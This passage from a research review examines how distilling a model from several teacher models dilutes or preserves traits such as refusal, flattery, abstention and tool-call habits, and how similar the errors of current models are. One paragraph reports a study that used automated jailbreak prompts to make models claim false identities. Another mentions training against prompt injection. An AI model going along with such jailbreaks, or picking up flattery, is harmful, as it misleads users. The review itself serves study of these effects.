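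Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model's answers implicitly carry that model's safety rules, and that several sets of rules give the student conflicting signals. They did not test this, and ordinary averaging could produce the same result. If every source affects the student in proportion to its share, students trained on each of the other three large models alone would need to average 58 per cent to produce the 50.8 per cent for four large sources. For small sources, the average would need to be 31 per cent to produce the 39.6 per cent. Training a separate student on each source would show whether averaging alone explains these results.

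They also acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the sources differ in family, safety training and response style as well as in number. Another weakness is that the grader is the same model whose judgements of summaries were strongly biased, and human graders did not check its scores.

The students lost much of their tendency to refuse harmful requests, even though all the sources probably share it to some degree. Dolly's everyday questions rarely call for a refusal, so the sources had few occasions to refuse.

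### Learning to refuse from several models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested refusal with training data that did concern safety. They trained six students from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a student on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

For 10,000 safety prompts, a separate scoring model picked the best and worst answers from one of three sources: the student itself, a pool of six models of similar size, or a pool of 11 that also included GPT-4o and four larger open models. In two other setups, a stronger model always wrote the preferred answer and the student wrote the rejected one. The researchers then tried to get the students to answer 100 harmful requests. The table gives averages over the six students, in per cent.

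| Source of the answer pairs | Fully harmful, as graded by GPT-4o | No refusal phrase found |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 14 | 54 |
| Pool of six models | 28 | 63 |
| Pool of 11 models | 22 | 36 |
| GPT-4o preferred, student rejected | 54 | 77 |
| Larger open model preferred, student rejected | 55 | 85 |

GPT-4o graded all six students as safest when they learned from their own answers and least safe when they learned from a single stronger model, with the pools in between. However, the pool of 11 produced the most explicit refusals. Students trained on their own answers often gave responses that didn't refuse but weren't fully harmful either.

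Using one stronger model probably gave a poor result because the student learned its style instead of its caution. When GPT-4o wrote all the preferred answers, a simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly from the student's own, and the training loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. A student could reach that loss just by writing more like GPT-4o. In a pool, the same model can write the preferred answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another, so style is a less reliable clue to which answer is preferred. Mixing would then usefully dilute the signal from one teacher's style while the scoring model keeps selecting for safety.

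Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for the stylistic clue in a similar setup, where the preferred answers were those people had chosen in an existing safety dataset. Matching the answers for length lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 51 to 49 per cent, and matching them for relevance or cleaning up the formatting did not lower it. The comparison between one stronger model and a pool is also imperfect, because the scoring model selected answers from the pools but not from the single model.

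### Variety over repeated rounds of training

Models trained repeatedly on generated text tend to lose the rarer features of their original data, which is called model collapse. Using several sources might slow it, and Schaffelder and Gatt found signs of this after a single round. They measured how predictable the students' answers were to the original 8B model, whose average perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on the single-source student's and 1.38 on the four-source student's. The fall to 1.26 is expected, because the single-source student was trained on the original model's own text, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words. The four-source student also used more varied wording than the single-source student, but the two did not differ significantly in variety of meaning.

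In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained them over ten rounds. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it equally among the copies for the next round. A single model predicted real text best when results were averaged over the first two or three rounds, but four copies did best over all ten. With a larger model, 16 copies did best over ten rounds.

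Using several copies may help because each retains information the others have lost. But with 16 copies, each also trains on only a sixteenth of the text, and Hodel and West argue that less training does less damage once the quality of the text has declined. The copies all came from the same base model, so the experiment provides little evidence about mixing model families.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, repeatedly trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures and the captioning model BLIP-2 on its own captions. In some runs they mixed in output from a different model that they kept frozen, so it never trained on the generated data. The table shows the results after ten rounds. A lower image score means the pictures are closer to real ones, and a higher caption score means the captions are closer to human ones.

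| Training data | Image score | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Output of the original, frozen model only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own latest output and a different frozen model's | 194.2 | 0.071 |

The different frozen model helped more than a frozen copy of the original, which suggests that variety matters as well as freshness. The added models may also have helped simply because they were better, although even a neighbouring version of Stable Diffusion improved the image score to 207.3. These figures are rough because the two best results have no margins of error, and the paper's description of the experiment and its table name different versions of Stable Diffusion as the one retrained.

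Adding a model did not help when it was also learning from generated data. When the image model and the caption model both trained on the pictures and captions they produced together, the scores were 312.5 and 0.009, worse than when each trained alone. Hu, Rostami and Thomason conclude that a frozen model acts as an anchor. They did not test two image models or two caption models that learned from each other.

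One result in their paper is closer to a disposition. After ten rounds of training on its own pictures, Stable Diffusion drew women more often when asked for people in various occupations, even occupations where it had already drawn mostly women. Its pictures also became more saturated. Reducing the saturation after every round reversed the shift towards women for most occupations, so the shift seems to have been a side effect of the colour drift. The test used only one model, but if several teachers drifted in the same way, mixing them would not remove that bias.

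### When one supplier dominates

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, varied the share of training text that came from one model, Microsoft's Phi-2. Eight small open models from six organisations, including Phi-2, wrote short continuations of human text. Liu and Han mixed these into a pool of 2,100 texts, of which Phi-2 supplied 12.5, 28, 50 or 90 per cent. They trained every model on the whole pool and repeated the process for five generations, starting each generation from the original weights.

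All eight models drifted towards a style that none of them had at the start. With equal shares, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand over the five generations. A sampling setting caused this by penalising words that a model had already used in a text. When Liu and Han removed the penalty, the rate of common words rose from one generation to the next. Mixing could not dilute the change, because the same setting had introduced it into every teacher's text. A developer who samples several teachers with the same unusual settings could create a shared trait in the same way.

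The other seven models ended up no closer to Phi-2's style when it supplied more of the pool. Its share mainly affected how fast they all drifted. With Phi-2 at 90 per cent, the group was about two and a half generations behind where it would have been with equal shares. At 50 per cent, it was 0.75 generations behind in one run and 1.3 in the other. A half share for another model, Qwen3-1.7B, did not slow the group. Liu and Han think a dominant supplier affects the group through how fast it changes itself. In their account, Phi-2 changed slowly when it supplied much of the pool, so it kept adding text in an earlier style.

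This does not contradict the dilution formula, which concerns a student that reproduces its training data closely. Liu and Han's models trained on the pool only once in each generation and then started afresh, so they had little chance to pick up Phi-2's habits. In an earlier study, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) kept training the same weights for fifteen generations, and the models' outputs converged even though every model supplied an equal share. Liu and Han suspect that models would converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence could accumulate across generations, as it might when a developer builds each new model by further training the last one.

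## How laboratories combine specialist teachers

Large developers increasingly mix teachers they have trained themselves. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a July survey, describes the method most of them settled on. The developer trains a separate expert for each of several subjects, such as mathematics, code and agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools), then combines the experts in one student by on-policy distillation. Training a single model on each subject in turn works less well, because skills gained in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next. The teachers are usually no bigger than the student. They are versions of the same base model, each trained further in one subject.

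### The developers' recipes

The name "multi-teacher on-policy distillation" comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi's specialist teachers cover search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, and the student can also act as its own teacher. The subject of the prompt determines which teacher scores the student's answer. Each token gets the usual log-ratio score, and by default Xiaomi adds a reward for outcomes such as a correct solution, so some of the student's changes may come from that reward rather than from the teachers.

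Xiaomi compared the student before and after distillation on twelve benchmarks. None measures safety, although one teacher specialised in it. The student's score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while its score for difficult requests rose from 50.0 to 54.1. The student's manner probably affects both scores, but the scores don't show which habits changed.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten teachers. The loss, computed over the whole vocabulary at every token, is the same weighted sum of divergences that leads to the geometric mean when every teacher scores every answer. But DeepSeek says the student learns from whichever expert suits the task, and it sorts the training examples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in memory at a time. Both details suggest that each example has one teacher. If so, in the earlier example of one teacher with a trait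 at 80 per cent and three at 2 per cent, the student would show the trait 80 per cent of the time on the first teacher's subject, rather than the geometric mean's 7 per cent. DeepSeek's listed evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, code and practical tasks such as Chinese writing and office work, but do not compare a disposition before and after distillation.

Other developers differ in how many teachers they use and what each one covers. In *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers are saved versions of the student from the end of earlier training stages, used to recover skills that later stages had eroded. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses five, four for coding and agentic work and one for general knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two, an agentic expert and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

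| Report | Teachers | Which teacher scores an answer | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Specialists in six kinds of task | The one for the prompt's subject | Probability of each token the student wrote |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten | Apparently the one for the task | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary |
| *GLM-5* | Versions from earlier training stages | The one whose training data supplied the prompt | Probability of each token the student wrote |
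| *Motif 3* | Seven | The one for the prompt's subject | Probability of each token the student wrote |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Five | The one for the prompt's subject | Logits at each token |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two | Depends on the type of task | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary |

Answer length also affects a teacher's influence when the student writes the answers, as *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out. Beam averages its loss over all the tokens in a batch. If the student's agentic answers were ten times as long as its conversational ones, and there were equal numbers of both prompts, the agentic teacher would get 91 per cent of the weight. Xiaomi avoids this by averaging the loss within each answer first.

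### A disposition measured before and after

NVIDIA came closest to measuring a disposition in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which also used more than ten teachers. NVIDIA trained one of them to follow instructions and to abstain when uncertain instead of making up an answer. On the OmniScience benchmark's non-hallucination score, the student rose from 46.3 before distillation to 77.9 after one round and 78.7 after two. The teacher scored 87.0, so the student closed 80 per cent of the gap.

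If ten teachers had equal weight on these questions and all but the specialist behaved like the untrained student, ordinary averaging would have raised the score by about four points, not 32. The gain was probably larger because the specialist supervised the relevant prompts almost alone. But NVIDIA did not report the other teachers' scores or train a student on this teacher alone, so it is unclear from these figures how much the mix diluted the habit.

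The same table suggests that habits may pass to the student more easily than difficult skills. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student closed only 17 per cent of the gap with its teacher. NVIDIA's explanation is that on-policy distillation works best when the student already produces the better behaviour some of the time, and it gives abstention as an example.

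Teachers from very different training pipelines combined poorly. NVIDIA dealt with this by first giving the student a brief warm-up on data similar to the teachers' training data. On GDPVal, a test of professional work, the student scored 46.7 after distillation with the warm-up and 35.3 without it, while the teacher scored 49.5. The warm-up could also bring in dispositions from outside the laboratory, because the reasoning teacher had trained on 40 billion tokens of generated text, most of it written by DeepSeek's models.

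NVIDIA's next report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), divides the teachers between two stages because some subjects improved quickly and then regressed. In the second stage, NVIDIA replaced the agentic and reasoning teachers with the student's own first-stage version to preserve those skills. It also limited how strongly a teacher could discourage a token, with a minimum score of about −0.22, compared with −3.4 for the discouraged token in the earlier example. With this limit, a new teacher that almost never flatters would take longer to suppress flattery the student already had.

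None of these reports compares the finished student with students that each learned from one specialist, which would reveal dilution. The reports also cover traits that the developers chose to train and knew how to test. Nemotron 3 Ultra had a teacher for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, but the table of results before and after distillation has no row for it. An unintended trait, such as flattering users who ask about code, is even less likely to appear in such a table.

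### Why a common base and division by subject matter

Assigning prompts by subject is per-corpus mixing, so each specialist's habits should probably reach the student undiluted on that specialist's own subject. This is an inference that the developers have not tested. Suppose Beam's alignment expert refuses dangerous requests more often than its agentic expert does. The student would learn to refuse them in conversation, but it might comply with a similar request during a long task with tools, where the agentic expert had supervised it.

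The common base has a separate effect. A shared starting point is the condition under which hidden traits pass most easily, and it also means that the specialists probably have most of their traits in common. Adding more specialists would then do little to cancel those traits. (Most experiments on hidden traits used text written by the teacher, so they are a less certain guide to on-policy training.)

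The student normally already has the traits that every specialist inherited from the base, so distillation doesn't need to transfer them. If a teacher and the student give a flattering phrase the same probability, its score, the log of the ratio of those probabilities, is zero, and training leaves it alone. The greater risk is a trait that specialisation adds to every teacher. DeepSeek, for example, had its models use written criteria to grade answers to tasks that are hard to check automatically, while training those same models on the grades. If specialists from one base graded in similar ways, they could all come to favour the same kind of answer, and no teacher would counteract it.

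Some developers merge the specialists' weights before distillation begins, which weakens the division by subject. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses the merged model as the starting student, which makes the student's text more like the teachers'. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that distillation can fail to recover some of the teachers' abilities even when all the teachers share a base, and that the student's starting weights strongly affect the result. Its method starts with an equal merger, then adds more of the specialists whose skills the student is missing.

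Merging changes the student's weights for every prompt, so it could spread a specialist's habits beyond its subject. Averaging weights shrinks only the changes that the specialists don't share, so shared habits would become stronger relative to the others on every subject. Distillation would then restore each specialist's habits on its own subject. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that merging alone recovers most of the gains from distillation, so merging could also have a considerable effect on dispositions.

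Repeating distillation could further strengthen traits the teachers share. Xiaomi suggests putting the distilled student back through specialist training to produce better teachers for the next student. If the rewards slightly favoured flattery in every subject, each cycle could make the models more flattering. But nothing in the proposal suggests absolute compounding within a single cycle.

### The decision to use a tool

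*When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that combining specialists can shift a disposition. It examines when a model makes a tool call, a structured request to a program such as a flight search, instead of answering the user directly. The researchers trained two teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one only on examples that ended in a tool call and the other only on examples that ended in a direct answer. A student from the same base then learned from both. Each of about 30,000 examples had a hidden tag that sent it to the right teacher, and the student wrote its own answer about four fifths of the time.

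The tool teacher's tendency to call tools spread beyond the prompts assigned to it. On held-out conversations, the student called a tool in 14.2 per cent of cases that needed a direct answer, up from 7.2 per cent before training. It also made 91.5 per cent of the necessary calls, up from 68.5 per cent. The direct-answer teacher almost never called tools on its own prompts, so a student that matched the assigned teacher on each prompt would almost never have made an unnecessary call.

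The problem did not show up in the overall training statistics. The student diverged from the two teachers about equally, with an average divergence per token 1.03 times as high on tool-call examples (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 1.43). But the average hid how unevenly the divergence was distributed, with the most divergent 1 per cent of tokens accounting for 41 per cent of the total.

An earlier version of the paper, *Diagnosing and Calibrating Tool-Call Boundary Drift in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, attributed the shift to "behaviour leverage". A word in an ordinary answer may affect only one phrase, but the marker that opens a tool call commits the model to a different kind of response. When Shen and colleagues replayed 3,000 of the students' responses, they found 80 in which the student had answered directly but the tool teacher would have made a call. Those 80 accounted for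 55.5 per cent of a measure that emphasises large disagreements. Unnecessary calls were more common but caused much less divergence, because the direct-answer teacher disagreed less strongly with what followed them.

The later version identifies a more specific cause. To save computation, each teacher returned probabilities only for its 32 most likely tokens, and the loss ignored all others. The tool teacher always ranked the opening marker first. The direct-answer teacher gave the marker an average probability of about six in a hundred million, and its list included the marker on only 0.4 per cent of prompts. As a result, the tool teacher encouraged the marker, while the direct-answer teacher hardly ever discouraged it directly, even when the student was about to make a mistake.

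The training signal was lopsided, as the size of its push on the marker shows. With the full vocabulary, the push would have been +0.020 on tool-call prompts and −0.041 on direct-answer prompts. With 32 tokens, it was +0.001 and practically zero, respectively. The shortened list would nevertheless look harmless, because its 32 tokens contained 99.99 per cent of the direct-answer teacher's probability.

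To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues restored the missing probability. When they restored it only at the start of the answer, the student wrote a few words and then called the tool anyway, so unnecessary calls fell only to 13.5 per cent. When they restored it at every position, the rate fell to 3.7 per cent. Adding an unrelated token with a similar probability left the rate at 13.3 per cent. The omitted marker was therefore a cause of the shift, although the experiment does not prove it was the only one.

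They also tested two less drastic corrections. Soft Clamp limits extreme disagreements by scaling any divergence above three times the batch average down to that threshold. If the average is 0.01, a token with a divergence of 0.30 counts as 0.03, and its effect on the weights shrinks to a tenth. The other correction adds the student's 32 most likely tokens to the teacher's list, so the teacher can discourage a marker that the student is likely to write. It made each training step 16 per cent slower. The table gives percentages for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs for the students that had two teachers.

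| Training | Qwen, unnecessary calls | Qwen, needed calls made | Llama, unnecessary calls | Llama, needed calls made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of example | 4.9 | 75.5 | 10.3 | 91.9 |
| Two teachers, 32 tokens each | 14.2 | 91.5 | 28.8 | 97.3 |
| The same with Soft Clamp | 9.0 | 86.5 | 22.4 | 95.1 |
| The same with the student's likeliest tokens added | 7.4 | 87.0 | 11.1 | 91.2 |
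| The same with the marker restored at every position | 3.7 | 79.1 | | |

Every correction also reduced the number of needed calls, because the student uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt. In longer conversations, restoring the marker at every position cut the rate of repeated tool calls from 15.1 to 6.8 per cent, but the share of conversations the student completed correctly also fell, from 7.0 to 3.4 per cent.

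A laboratory can avoid this omission by using the whole vocabulary, as DeepSeek and Beam do. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that losing the probabilities of alternative tokens may do more damage when a student has many specialist teachers. In Motif 3's version, the teacher scores whichever token the student wrote. If the student gave the marker a probability of 9 per cent and then wrote it, the direct-answer teacher's score would be about −14, a very strong correction. However, NVIDIA found that using the full vocabulary gave worse results on some agentic tests than using the written token alone.

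Shen and colleagues did not train a student with the full vocabulary, so it is unclear how much of the shift would have remained. They also did not train one on the tool teacher alone, so their experiment can't show how far the direct-answer teacher diluted the tool teacher's habit. It does show that the way two teachers' signals combine can change a disposition.

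## How much today's models have in common

Mixing teachers can dilute only the traits they don't share, so the outcome depends on how alike the teachers are. Current models from different companies make many of the same mistakes and often give similar answers to open-ended questions, although their styles are easy to tell apart. Researchers have measured these similarities far more often than similarities in disposition.

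### Similar ideas in recognisable styles

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Their main results cover 25 models that each answered every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

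A single model also repeated itself, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. A second model may therefore add little more variety of ideas than sampling the first one again.

Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak baseline because two answers to the same request share a subject no matter who writes them. People might also compare time to a river, but Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do (cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

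Models nevertheless have distinctive styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They then altered the texts to find out what the classifier relied on.

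| What the classifier could use | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| The original text | 97.1 |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| The words in random order | 88.9 |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bold type | 73.1 |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

The paraphrases and summaries show that the models also differ in what they choose to include, not just in their wording.

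A classifier can tell two models apart with high accuracy even if they differ only slightly. If each of a hundred independent clues pointed to the right model 60 per cent of the time, together they would identify it about 98 per cent of the time. Two teachers can therefore have many small differences and still prefer the same metaphor. Mixing them would preserve that shared preference while blurring the differences.

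### The same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. On the first, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 42 per cent of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 13 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, they did so on 60 per cent, compared with an expected 33 per cent.

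Coming from the same company raised agreement only slightly, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, after allowing for the models' accuracy and, on the first, other features such as architecture. Accuracy mattered more on the second leaderboard. The analysis predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate will agree on about 74 per cent.

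Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 49 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 3 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 52 per cent of questions. If they agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues grouped models by accuracy and compared only those from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

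Both studies define chance as picking evenly among the wrong options, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. If every model independently picked the most tempting of three wrong options in 75 per cent of its failures and each of the others in 12.5 per cent, two models would agree on 59 per cent of their shared failures, almost the figure on the second leaderboard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that such estimates depend on what the analyst means by independence and on which models and questions are included. With some choices, the excess agreement almost disappears.

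Teachers may agree on a wrong answer because the question makes it tempting or because they share a training history, but the cause may not matter for mixing. If every teacher picks the same wrong option, the student will get that option from all of them.

### How many independent teachers?

A correlation between models' errors converts into an effective number of teachers using the earlier formula. Several studies from 2026 provide suitable figures.

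*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the newest models. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, and it also tested three Gemini models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities.

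| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| The same | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Kohli | Nine from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
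| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 small models | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The conversion assumes that the developer averages the teachers with equal weights and that their errors vary by similar amounts. It leaves out any constant bias the teachers share. Most importantly, it estimates how well averaging would cancel errors on that task, and the number for a trait such as flattery could be higher or lower.

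The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are. If two forecasters each give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points, even if 70 per cent was a reasonable forecast. Surprising outcomes therefore make everyone's errors correlate. Human forecasters face the same surprises, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for their error correlations.

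*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, but it calculates this by comparing the spread of their votes with random voting. Accurate models would agree because they were right, and this method would count that agreement as dependence too.

Choosing teachers from different companies did little to make their errors more independent in these tests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, and those of the three Gemini models at 0.40. Mixing models of different ability helped more, because the leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But greater independence did not guarantee greater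 accuracy, as a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a partial exception. It scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks and found eight models whose scores had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the eight. If all ten models' scores vary by similar amounts, an equal mix of them would have an effective number of at least 1.5. Dropping seven of the eight similar models would make the mix more diverse, with an effective number of at least 2.2.

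Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the answer key could account for some of these failures. But if the failures are real, no mix of those 67 teachers would give a student correct answers to those problems.

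### Habits and judgements

Similar mistakes and similar sentences are only indirect evidence of similar dispositions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats similarity of meaning and correlated failure as separate properties and warns that counting companies or model families can overstate diversity.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, came closer to measuring dispositions. They compared 18 models from eight companies on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms, although some were the same model with different reasoning settings. They counted a tool as mandatory if every model that completed the task used it, and otherwise as optional. To cancel a flight, for example, every successful model has to call the cancellation tool, but some also look up the reservation first to double-check.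 Double-checking across many tasks is a disposition, since a model can succeed without it.

The overall score averages three measures: agreement on optional tools, similarity in the order of actions (such as checking after making a change), and similarity in how models reuse the results of earlier tool calls. The comparison model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode.

| Model | Agreement on optional tools, per cent | Overall similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, per cent |
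|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.5 | 71.5 |

Yang and colleagues report that pairs of models from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more alike than pairs from different families. That gap is fairly large, given that all 18 models' similarity to Claude fell between 71.5 and 84.3 per cent, but it rests on only three pairs. Two Claude models were 87.2 per cent alike, two DeepSeek models 86.7 per cent, and a DeepSeek model and a Claude model 81.1 per cent.

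Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as closely as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. When both models in a pair completed a task, Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on 66 per cent of optional tools, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 20 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 inherited these habits from Claude, but the resemblance was less consistent than they imply. When both models failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (39 per cent) than with Claude (36 per cent).

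They also tested whether distillation can produce such a resemblance. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing customer-service tasks, and used DeepSeek-R1, which had not taught it, as a comparison. Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. This shows that a student can acquire a teacher's tool habits along with its skill. The training examples came from one of the study's benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the habits would carry over to different work.

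*Agreement Overstates Evidence* repeated its test with pairs of responses from a safety dataset and found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On average, the models agreed with the dataset's labels only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent in the other test. They may share a standard of safety that differs from the one behind the labels. If so, a student of all three would probably learn their shared standard almost undiluted, whether or not it was better. However, unclear or mistaken labels could produce the same correlation.

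Kohli's nine models shared a more specific leaning, towards answering "contradiction". All nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a majority vote would be wrong on those pairs too. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of the mistakes on these pairs were answers of "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5 per cent of all the pairs.

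None of these studies compared flattery or expressions of doubt across companies. Models from different companies may also share a bias in favour of machine-written text, but Schaffelder and Gatt measured it only in Llama students.

### Signs that models learned from one another

Companies rarely disclose all the models whose text they train on. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this in two ways. In one, another model rated how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, only slightly higher than Qwen-Max.

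To check the score, they trained a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. On one set of prompts, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This confirms that imitation raises the score, but learning to answer well in a common format could also raise it.

Their second test used automated jailbreak prompts to get models to contradict their own identity, for example by claiming to be Claude. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did this most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. Base models, which have not had chat training, were especially prone to it. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B claimed a false identity in 21 per cent of attempts, and the chat version never did.

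Lee and colleagues interpret this as more distillation in base models. Another possible explanation is that the web contains many chatbot conversations and base models have not yet learned their own names. Chat training could then correct the name but leave other borrowed habits in place, so a model that identifies itself correctly may still have learned from other models.

Sun and colleagues also left one model out of the classifier's training and recorded which of the other models it attributed that model's answers to. With Grok left out, it attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the remaining models, so Grok may not resemble ChatGPT closely, even if it resembles the others less.

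Their training experiments gave clearer results. Students built on Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT conversations. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But when one copy of Qwen was trained on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, the classifier told them apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy. In these tests, the text a student learned from affected its style more than the company that built it did.

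### Why the cause matters

Distillation can therefore make models more alike in style and tool use, but the experiments don't show how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from distillation. Models also learn from many of the same web pages, and their developers may reward the same kinds of answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or contamination from generated text as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

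Chat training might make models sound less alike while making their mistakes more alike, but the evidence comes from two studies that used different models and prompts. Sun and colleagues' classifier told four base models apart 87.3 per cent of the time and their chat versions 96.3 per cent of the time, which suggests that chat training made their styles more distinct. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and that this link was stronger in chat models.

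*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested one form of preference training directly, using reinforcement learning on three small open models. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This counts against the idea that preference training always makes errors more alike, but it doesn't show what happens when large companies collect similar ratings and train on them for much longer.

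If a trait comes from common web data, the student probably has it before distillation begins, so its matched control would show the trait too, and choosing different teachers would not remove it. If the trait comes from preference training, a teacher whose developer rewarded something else could dilute it.

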